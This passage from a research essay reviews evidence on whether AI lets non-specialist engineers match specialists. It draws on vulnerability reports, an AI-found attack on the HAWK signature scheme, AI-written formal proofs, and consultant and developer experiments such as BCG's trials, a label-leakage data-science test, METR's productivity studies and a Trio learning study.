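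Better reports can make it harder to sort the valid from the invalid. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a speaker at the security conference DEF CON who called the AI-generated reports of early 2026 "slop". Later reports were mostly valid, but the remaining bad ones were so convincing that maintainers were tempted to write a fix without confirming that the problem was real. In the reliability formula, *p* went up and *d* went down.

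Someone then has to write the fix. According to the pancake article, more than 100 developers worked for about two months on Firefox's AI-assisted security fixes, 271 of which came from Mythos and shipped in a single release. Radare2 has over a million lines of code and one main maintainer, who works on it as a hobby under a rule that known vulnerabilities get fixed within 24 hours. Cornelißen's much smaller scanning project checks each finding and attaches a repeatable demonstration before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The projects differ too much to attribute this fix rate to the checking alone, but maintainers plausibly act faster when someone else has already sorted the findings.

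A general engineer with a current model can therefore find real vulnerabilities that specialists missed, which would have been rare a few years ago. But this doesn't mean the engineer can secure a program. A list of 50 flaws, of which 20 matter, is useful to a maintainer who can tell which 20, but an engineer who can't may spend the week on the wrong ones, or fix a flaw in the incomplete way that Mierczuk and colleagues observed.

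### The attack on HAWK

In cryptography, a still more specialised field, someone from outside the field obtained a result that experts had missed. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Such schemes let a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers include Leo Ducas, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys.

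HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attack uses a symmetry of HAWK's lattice, a way of moving the grid so that it lands exactly on itself. Every lattice has trivial symmetries, such as reversing all directions at once. Researchers had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a less obvious symmetry could use it in an attack, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently until Mythos found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as strong as their designers intended, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

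The one researcher who worked with Mythos had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Anthropic describes the researcher's contribution as project management, such as advising the agents on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. The agents read the literature, did the mathematics and ran the experiments. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, and another worked out how to use it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use.

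This is strong evidence for the first of the three comparisons, between a non-specialist with AI and specialists without it, although the specialists may have used other AI tools. It's almost as strong for the model alone, because the researcher supplied so little of the mathematics. It doesn't give a success rate, because Anthropic published its strongest attacks and doesn't report how many attempts on other schemes failed. No lattice specialist got 60 hours with the same model for comparison.

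The HAWK result was also easy to check, because the researcher could run the attack on a key and see whether it recovered the secret. A second result in the same article could not be checked this way. It concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos found an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still far too slow for anyone to run.

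The first runs ended with messages that AES was too well studied for an improvement, and a cryptographer might well have agreed. The researcher's later prompts mostly told the model to keep looking for something worth publishing. Mythos produced the main idea within days. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, and Anthropic estimates that its staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to validate it and write the paper. A specialist would presumably have needed much less time, so the lack of expertise here slowed checking far more than discovery.

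### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal verification removes much of that checking. It starts with a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do, written in a logical language. Someone then writes a proof that the code meets the specification for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

A proof checker makes a model's unreliable reasoning much less of a problem. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The engineer doesn't have to read the accepted proof, whereas in code review someone has to notice the error.

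Until recently, proving software correct took too much work for almost everyone. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of C have been proved to meet their specification. The proof took 20 person-years and is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to find crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned each test into a formal statement that the program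 doesn't fail on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude then had to prove that statement for the compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs. The proofs came to about 180 million lines.

Fuzzing checks a program only on the inputs it happens to try, while a proof covers every input within the limit. This mattered in practice, because Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, an XML parsing library, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory allocated for them.

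Comparing 123 libraries with 20 person-years for one kernel exaggerates the progress. The seL4 proof covers what the program does, while most of Claude's proofs show only that certain failures can't happen, so a library could pass and still give wrong answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees apply only to those 239 entry points and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They may not hold on a real machine that differs from the model. In one case Claude proved more, showing that the Linux code for a common compression format follows the format's published standard.

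Even so, 180 million lines of proof is far more than people could have written by hand. Expert guidance also seems to matter less than it did. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert at Galois, a formal methods company, found that an earlier version of Claude Code could complete many difficult steps by itself but still needed the expert as a "project manager". Anthropic's project also had expert help, from the verification company Theorem, so it doesn't show how far a general engineer would get without it.

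### Choosing what to prove

The web shop's invoices show what a proof can't supply. Here is the faulty function, in Python:

```
def get_invoice(user, number):
    return invoices.get(number)
```

An engineer might ask an agent to prove that its code meets this specification: *for every user and every number, the function finishes without crashing and returns the invoice with that number, or nothing if there is no such invoice.* Even if the checker accepts the agent's proof, every customer can read every other customer's invoices, because the specification doesn't limit users to their own.

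A security specialist would add a condition: *the function returns an invoice only if it belongs to the user who asked.* The code above breaks this rule whenever a user asks for someone else's invoice, so no valid proof exists and the agent has to change the code:

```
def get_invoice(user, number):
    invoice = invoices.get(number)
    if invoice is not None and invoice.owner == user:
        return invoice
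    return None
```

The checker worked perfectly both times. In the formula's terms, *d* is 1 for any violation of the specification, whoever is using the tool, but the proof doesn't reveal mistakes in the specification itself. The new rule may also be wrong. Perhaps the shop's accountants need to see all invoices, or two employees of one customer share an account. The code doesn't contain the answer, so someone who knows the business has to decide.

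Some specifications need little specialist knowledge. Almost every program should avoid crashing, so one method could serve 123 libraries, and a published standard can provide the rules for a compression format. Other specifications depend on knowing how attackers work. Suppose a program compares a secret code with what a visitor typed and stops at the first wrong character. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly, so an attacker who measures the delays can work out the secret one character at a time. A specification that covers only the program's answers permits this attack. An engineer who had never heard of such attacks wouldn't think to include the running time, and the checker would accept the proof without it.

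## Experiments in which people do specialists' work with AI

Most of the evidence so far comes from models working alone, and the factoring records and the attack on HAWK are individual successes reported without a failure rate. In a few experiments that address the question more directly, researchers gave people work from another profession, let some or all of them use AI, and graded their results alongside those of professionals in that field. But only some of the outsiders were software engineers, and the specialists were data scientists and writers, not GPU programmers or security engineers.

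### Consultants doing data science

The management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran the largest of these experiments on its own staff in spring 2024. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues analysed the work of 487 consultants, who each attempted two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes per task. Some consultants, chosen at random, could use GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The others learned to search Google and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. As a benchmark, 44 of BCG's data scientists volunteered to work without AI.

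In the coding task, participants wrote Python to clean and combine two messy sales files and find the top five customers. In the statistics task, they corrected a flawed analysis plan of the kind ChatGPT produces, interpreted charts and worked out probabilities. In the prediction task, they used old football results to measure how predictable each match was. The scores below are in points relative to the data scientists' average:

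| Task | Without AI | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4, already able to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | −5 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | −5 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | −20 |

The consultants with GPT-4 reached roughly 75% to 90% of the data scientists' average. BCG reports that on the coding task, consultants who had never written code reached 84% of that average with GPT-4 and 29% without AI.

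But almost nobody got the coding task right. Five of the 167 consultants who submitted code with GPT-4's help named the correct customers, and none of the 133 who submitted code without it did. Wiles and colleagues had planned to grade the final answer, but because so few were correct, they instead graded the share of ten necessary steps each consultant completed.

A small gap in how often two people get each step right can produce a large gap in how often they get the whole task right. Suppose one person gets each step right 84% of the time and another 70%, and their errors are independent. That is a 14-point gap, like the one between the data scientists and the consultants. The first person gets all ten steps right 17% of the time (0.84¹⁰) and the second only 3% (0.70¹⁰). These step rates are invented, so they don't measure the data scientists' reliability, but they show why someone who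 scores 86% as high as a specialist isn't necessarily 86% as reliable.

The prediction score probably exaggerates the gap between consultants and data scientists. The task has no single right answer, so the score measures how far a participant's numbers are from those of the nearest data scientist. Data scientists can't score badly because their own answers are included in the comparison, while a consultant who chose a sound but unusual method would lose points.

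The consultants who said they could code but weren't experts are the closest group in this trial to general engineers. With GPT-4, they came close to the data scientists on two tasks, one of which involved no coding. BCG suggests that programming had taught them to break a problem into parts they could check. If so, software engineers would probably benefit too, but people who can code may simply know more statistics.

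BCG also points out that the consultants often clean data with other tools, so they knew what a correct result should look like, even if they couldn't have written the Python.

After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. Those who had used it did no better than those who hadn't, so the extra ability lasted only while they had the tool. However, they had only ninety minutes to learn and hadn't been told to expect a test. The GPT-4 users had also become worse at judging what it could do. They rated its chance of solving four problems that it couldn't solve, such as choosing the next move in noughts and crosses, 5 to 10 points higher than the others did. Someone who overrates the tool has less reason to check its work, but consultants who were overconfident before the trial still gained nearly as much from GPT-4 as everyone else.

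### When the AI's answer is wrong

An earlier trial at BCG shows how AI can mislead people even in their own field. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes the experiment, which involved 758 consultants and the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers gave 373 of them a task they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. The consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential to grow. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, but their interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

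Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. If GPT-4's own answer was wrong every time, then *p* was zero and its users' success rates are rough estimates of *df*, the chance that a specialist notices a wrong draft and repairs it. These estimates, 0.60 to 0.71, are slightly above the 0.56 of the invented specialist in the earlier example, but they may be too high because some consultants probably worked out the answer before they asked GPT-4.

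Wrong answers were also more convincing when consultants used AI. Graders who didn't know which brand was right scored the arguments for coherence. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10, and those with AI averaged about 1.5 points higher. A manager who judged the advice by how well it read would have been more likely to accept the AI users' mistakes.

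This experiment shows that a plausible but wrong AI draft can mislead specialists. It can't show how often that happens, because it used a single task that the researchers chose so that an old model would fail.

### Near and distant outsiders

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from Stanford and Harvard, describes an experiment at IG Group, a British online trading company. It compared employees whose usual work was more or less similar to the task, which was to plan an article for the company's website and then write it. Randomly selected participants could use the company's own AI tool. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts who regularly write such articles, 26 marketing specialists who don't, and 40 technologists, such as software developers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into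 Experts*).

IG's executives graded the work from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these averages, among others:

| | Plan, without AI | Plan, with AI | Article, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, the technologists planned articles better than analysts without it and almost as well as analysts with it. But their writing was about 13% worse than that of the analysts and marketers with AI, and the tool had hardly improved it. Rand reports that their average writing score was 3.38 without AI and 3.42 with it, though Harvard Business Review has these two figures the other way round.

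The researchers interviewed the participants to find out why. Candelon and Bojinov (2026) explain in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* that the technologists edited the AI's draft as if it were technical documentation. They cut the calls to action, removed what they saw as spin, and shortened the text below the length that works best for search engines. One data scientist, who had never written such an article, admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" In the reliability formula, the technologists had a high *h*, which means they often spoiled parts of the draft that were right.

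Harvard Business Review reports that many technologists pasted in the AI's text, which can't have made the text worse. Without a grade for the AI's unedited article, it's hard to tell whether the technologists scored badly because they changed too much or too little.

Programmers can make the same mistake. A GPU kernel may contain a barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for one another. It looks like wasted time to someone who doesn't know why it is there. The kernel may even pass its tests without the barrier, because the threads usually happen to finish in the right order.

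Vendraminelli and colleagues attribute the results to "knowledge distance", so how they apply to software depends on how far a general engineer is from the specialty. A web developer who takes on a GPU kernel shares much of the specialist's knowledge, such as how to read code, reproduce a bug and write a test. In those respects the developer resembles IG's marketers, who matched the analysts. But many lines in a kernel are there because of how the hardware works, and in understanding those lines the developer may be closer to the technologists.

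The evidence for a match is also weak. If half of the 12 analysts had the tool, their average with AI comes from only six people, and changing one person's grade by one point would move it by 0.17. The grades measured how good the executives thought the articles were, which isn't the same as whether code is correct. The tool also dated from 2024, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the point at which AI stops helping outsiders to shift as models improve.

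### A data-science task with a trap

The experiment by Ma and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University addresses the question most closely, because everyone produced code with the same agent and some participants were software engineers working outside their own area. The task was a take-home test that the company had used to hire data scientists. Applicants had several days to complete it without AI, while the 20 participants had 30 minutes and used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running as an agent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

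Participants had to predict which employees would leave from records of working habits, such as hours spent in meetings. The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions warned participants that they would have to create a substitute for this information. The AI agent did this in a way that could mislead them.

A model of this kind learns from examples that come with the right answer, called the label. Label leakage occurs when the model's inputs give away the label in a way that wouldn't be possible in real use. Suppose the agent decides that anyone who works more than ten hours a week outside normal hours counts as having left:

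| Employee | After-hours work per week | Invented label | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 hours | left | stayed |
| Ben | 12 hours | left | left |
| Chloe | 3 hours | stayed | left |
| Dev | 2 hours | stayed | stayed |

The agent then trains a model to predict the invented label and includes after-hours work among the inputs. The model learns the ten-hour rule and predicts the label for all four employees, an accuracy of 100%. Its predictions match what really happened for only two of the four, which is no better than chance. Testing the model on people not in the training data, the usual safeguard, doesn't help here because the same rule produced their labels too.

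A data scientist can build a sound prototype by keeping the columns that define the label out of the inputs, or by using earlier weeks to predict something in a later week. Either way, the report should say that the accuracy means little until the company supplies records of real departures. If the label is made from a risk score that combines several columns, deleting only the score doesn't remove the leak, because the model still has those columns.

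### What experts and novices delivered

Two of the researchers checked the grades of all eight experts and 12 novices. Completeness measured whether the work contained what the instructions asked for. Validity covered how participants handled the missing label, chose a substitute, dealt with leakage and tested the model. For understanding, participants had to explain afterwards what they had built.

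| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole program and showed its outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Trained a model without leakage | 2 of 8 | 2 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |

The novices' work was more complete, but the only participants who noticed the circularity or deliberately avoided it were two data scientists. Two novices still trained models without leakage, apparently without realizing it.

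The sample is far too small to show that experts are more reliable at this task. If one more of the six experts who trained a model had fallen into the trap, only 17% of them would have avoided it, against 22% of the nine novices. The validity scores also leave out three people who produced essentially nothing. Someone could lose every point for leakage but still earn points for the rest, so the experts' average of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of their work was correct.

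The gap in understanding is larger, although three of the eight experts scored zero while others got the highest scores in the study. No novice scored above 60%, so expertise seems to have made a good understanding possible without guaranteeing any. One of the three experts who scored zero, a data scientist with more than ten years' experience, explained, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." This participant handed the work to three sub-agents, didn't look at what they were doing and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

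### The software engineers

Four of the five software engineers in the study counted as novices at data science, so they are general engineers in the sense used here. One, with over ten years' experience, refused to build the model and delivered nothing. Another started several sub-agents, which took longer than expected and didn't finish in time. A third had agents criticise one another's work and handed in a complete notebook that contained the leak. The fourth gave the agent one step at a time to follow what it was doing. None of the four noticed the circularity or deliberately avoided it.

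Four people are too few to represent a profession, and three of them had been in their jobs for five years or less. But the engineer whose agents reviewed one another did what many people would recommend to someone without a specialist to ask, and it didn't work. A designer tried something similar, sending only two prompts in the session, one with the instructions and one asking whether the result met all the requirements. The designer's notebook got full marks for completeness but also had the leak.

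Even a stronger reviewing model might have missed the leak. For preliminary grading, the researchers used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and gave it criteria that described the leak in detail. They corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on the leakage item, where it sometimes failed to spot the problem. If a model can miss an error described in its grading criteria, an engineer who doesn't know what to ask about can't rely on it to find one.

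Careful supervision was slow. The four people who questioned the agent's output critically were all experts, and their work averaged 62% for validity but only 16% for completeness. Those who skimmed the output averaged 52% and 79%. The time limit may therefore have hidden part of the experts' advantage. With a few more hours, the careful experts could presumably have finished, whereas the novices who had already finished had no reason to suspect anything was wrong. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI narrowed skill differences when time was short and favoured experts when it wasn't.

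Most of the novices also overestimated how closely they supervised the agents. Before the session, participants rated on a five-level scale how much human involvement their usual work with agents needs. Two researchers then rated how involved they actually were during the session. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none were more involved, while the experts' ratings were about right on average. The unfamiliar task may explain some of this, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about surveys in which developers report that they always check AI-generated code.

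Ma and colleagues present all these findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. The sample was small, all the participants worked for one company, and the researchers chose the task partly because it contained a trap. Better models than Claude Sonnet 4.6 were available by the time the study came out in October 2026, and one of them might avoid the leak without help.

### What the experiments compare

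BCG's data-science trial compares non-specialists who have AI with specialists who don't, which is the comparison most favourable to the claim that AI makes generalists more reliable than specialists. The consultants with AI still scored lower on average than the specialists on all three tasks, though on coding the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 points behind to 2 points ahead. IG's planning task makes the same comparison, and the outsiders with AI did better than the specialists.

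The IG trial also compares outsiders with specialists who have the same tool, as does the experiment by Ma and colleagues. Specialists kept an advantage over distant outsiders in writing, and possibly over novices in the validity of their data science. The trial with 758 consultants compares specialists who have AI with specialists who don't. It makes none of the three comparisons because everyone in it was working in their own field.

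None of these experiments was designed to compare people using AI with AI alone, but there are some clues about how they compare. The agent that Ma and colleagues used introduced leakage by default when it worked alone, whereas four of the 15 models that participants trained with its help were free of leakage. The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), on a competition in industry-specific data science, found that people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone.

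All these results depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-4 couldn't solve BCG's data-science tasks by itself, and the agent's default answer to the hiring test was wrong. A specialist's skill at catching and repairing mistakes matters most when *p* is close to zero, so the gap should be much smaller on work that the assistant usually gets right. METR's trials and one with the Python library Trio at least used professional developers and ordinary programming tasks.

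## Experiments with developers in familiar and unfamiliar code

An AI assistant should save more time for newcomers to a codebase than for its maintainers, who already know the code. But newcomers are also less likely to notice the assistant's mistakes, so their finished work may be less reliable. Most experiments with developers have measured the time saved, and only a few provide evidence about the reliability of the work.

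### Maintainers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which is now mainly of historical interest because it used the tools of February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it, so they were specialists in that code. Each developer listed real issues they wanted to fix and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

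The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Across 246 issues, AI instead increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

The 19% figure is weak evidence about today's agents, but the gap between felt and measured speed is still a reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how AI affects their work. These developers were experienced and doing familiar work, yet they were wrong about whether the tool sped them up or slowed them down. This doesn't show that they also misjudged whether their code was correct.

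The trial measured speed, and its design would have hidden most differences in reliability. Changes had to meet the projects' usual high standards, so a bad AI draft mostly wasted the developer's time and seldom ended up as bad code in the project. Becker and colleagues found that the submitted changes were of similar quality with and without AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. The 44% figure isn't an estimate of *p*, the chance that a complete draft is right, because a suggestion is usually much smaller than a whole task. But these specialists clearly threw away or rewrote a lot of what the assistant gave them. A newcomer who accepted more of it might have finished sooner and delivered worse code.

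During the second half of the trial, developers also rated their experience with each type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). AI slowed them more on tasks they rated 4 or 5 than on the others, and more on tasks they could do without looking anything up. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence, because they examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and had too little data to test so many reliably.

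The developers' comments fit the pattern. One thought AI had saved three hours on a first use of Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points when a programmer saves work to a project. For another, Cursor found a testing function they hadn't known about in their own project. But one developer said an agent couldn't possibly do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. Another explained that a model would lack the context to keep a particular line that handles an odd case in older data. A general engineer would lack that context too, and might accept a draft that removed the line.

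Even when a task was unfamiliar, these developers knew the project well, so the trial can't show how much AI helps someone new to the code. Becker and colleagues write only that their results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time in unfamiliar codebases.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarizes larger trials of GitHub Copilot, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week, and junior developers again gained the most. This is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar code, because a junior may know a codebase well and a senior may be new to it. A smaller trial at Google found that seniors were faster with AI than juniors. The Copilot trials counted finished tasks and didn't measure code quality directly.

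### METR's second trial

In August 2025, when many developers were already using coding agents, METR started a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trust this kind of experiment. The ten developers who had also taken part in the earlier trial were 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new recruits were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero.

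The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who did something else while an agent worked also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

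This probably makes AI look less useful than it was, because the trial is missing the people and tasks that stood to gain most. TFD (2026) tried to estimate the size of this effect in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD put the overall time saving at 6%, with 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even though their predictions in the first trial were far too optimistic overall. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those that gained most, which raised the estimated saving to 20%. This is a rough guess, and TFD deliberately made choices that pushed it upwards.

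The trial provides even less evidence about reliability. Some developers told METR that using AI on a task changed the quality of their code or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. METR doesn't report which version was better. If the finished work differs, the completion times aren't directly comparable.

The results don't settle the question of familiarity either. Some of the new recruits' projects were smaller and less mature, and Becker and colleagues had expected AI to be more useful on such projects, but the new recruits' estimated saving was smaller than the other group's. The difference may not be real, because the intervals are so wide and so many tasks are missing.

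### What METR has tried since

METR has since looked for ways to measure the effect of AI without asking people to give it up. In one analysis, METR (2026) gave a language model 5,305 records of METR staff's work with Claude Code and had it estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. For the seven staff members, the estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the work had taken. These estimates include tasks that nobody would have bothered with before AI, so they don't measure how much faster the staff did their important work.

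Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. They typically reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains in value of ten times or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

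In the newest experiment, a pilot that METR published on 30 November 2026 as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, participants all used AI and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular use). METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Because the task was fixed, developers couldn't hold back the jobs on which AI would help most. The same design would be a good way to compare general engineers with performance specialists who have the same model, but the pilot only compared two models.

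### Learning an unfamiliar library

Software engineers often have to use libraries that are new to them, which is a small-scale version of working outside their specialty. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the effect of AI in that situation. Their 52 participants used Python at least once a week, and more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. A randomly chosen half could ask a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

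The two groups worked at about the same speed. The assistant could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks, but many people didn't ask for them, and some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The assistant may have helped more people finish. All 26 participants with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second. If AI made no difference, all four would still end up in the same group about 11% of the time, so this isn't strong evidence. In a pilot with 20 people, 90% of those with AI finished, compared with 60% of those without it, partly because those without it got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main trial.

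The clearest result was on the quiz of what participants had learned, where those who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. The AI group scored lower at every level of coding experience, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging.

People without AI probably learned more about debugging because they had more practice at it. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, against one for the typical participant with it. Many of the extra errors came from the ideas that make Trio different from ordinary Python. One of the tasks involved a function that waits 2.1 seconds and then prints a greeting. A beginner might write:

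```
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")
```

This prints the greeting immediately. In Trio, calling `trio.sleep` only prepares a pause, and the programmer has to write `await` in front of the call to make the program pause. Python warns that the pause "was never awaited", which is puzzling the first time. Someone who has worked out what the warning means will probably spot a missing `await` in an assistant's code later.

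Debugging skill affects the chances of noticing (*d*) and repairing (*f*) a wrong draft. These chances mattered little during the trial because the assistant could solve both tasks, but they matter when the same person uses Trio for something harder. Suppose that relying on AI while learning leaves someone with a 0.20 chance of doing both (*df*) instead of 0.35 (invented numbers). That lowers reliability by less than one percentage point on tasks that the assistant gets right 95% of the time, but by six points on tasks that it gets right 60% of the time. AI can therefore make an engineer's work more reliable on the current task but less reliable on a later, harder one than if they had learned the library without relying on it.

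It's unclear how large this effect is in practice. The quiz came right after an hour-long session, while engineers build skill over months. At work, they can also ask an assistant for help with debugging. An engineer who will never use Trio again loses little by not learning it.

### Ways of using AI that preserved understanding

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the people with AI into six groups:

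| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
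| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI and took about as long. Those who handed over all the coding finished only a few minutes sooner. The people who kept sending errors back to the assistant were the slowest and understood the least. A general engineer might well work this way to make up for not knowing the field.

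These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have already been more curious or better at programming, so others might not learn as much by using it the same way. Pasting the AI's code didn't seem to matter in itself, since people who retyped it by hand scored no better.

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in this trial did, though they didn't test any agents. They reason that participants using the chat assistant still had to decide what to ask and put the answer into their program. An agent writes and tests the code itself, and its user may never see the error messages.

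### Changing an unfamiliar program

Engineers working in someone else's code may have to learn a new library, but they also have to work out how hundreds of files fit together. Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, studied this with ten advanced students who had worked in industry for about two and a half years on average. The students had to repair user registration in a 35,000-line web application, which required changes to five files. Five students could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and the other five could only search the web.

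This experiment comes closer to measuring reliability than the speed trials, because it counts who delivered a working change. Three of the five participants with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. With so few people, a gap at least this large in ChatGPT's favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Still, the result points in the same direction as the completion rates in the Trio trial and its pilot. AI probably makes newcomers more likely to finish a small, clearly described job in unfamiliar code. None of these experiments shows whether newcomers with AI are as likely to get the job right as developers who know the code, because no such developers attempted the tasks.

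Anderson and colleagues also rated how well each participant understood the program afterwards, from answers to questions and a sketch of its structure:

| Understanding | Succeeded with ChatGPT | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Medium | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Low | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

ChatGPT seems to have enabled the participants who partly understood the program to succeed, but not the one who understood little. That participant gave ChatGPT the relevant files and had it write most of the code, which went well until errors appeared during testing. By then the participant had a mistaken idea of how the web page communicated with the rest of the program and had included it in questions to ChatGPT. The answers built on the mistake and didn't help. An predicted this, arguing that a novice's misconceptions can end up in a model's draft.

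In another case, ChatGPT wrongly described a piece of code as part of the database layer and recommended calling it directly. The participant made the change and moved on, thinking that part of the job was done. When an error appeared later, the participant spent about an hour asking ChatGPT about it in different ways without questioning the original advice. A maintainer would probably have known which layer the code belonged to.

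ChatGPT also corrected one participant, who had misunderstood its advice and changed the wrong function. It kept repeating the correct advice until the participant understood. But it wrongly suggested changing an existing definition, because the same participant hadn't shown it all the relevant ones. The participant checked the code before acting, supplied the missing definitions and eventually got the right answer. This participant and the fastest of the three who succeeded with ChatGPT used it for suggestions but wrote the code themselves.

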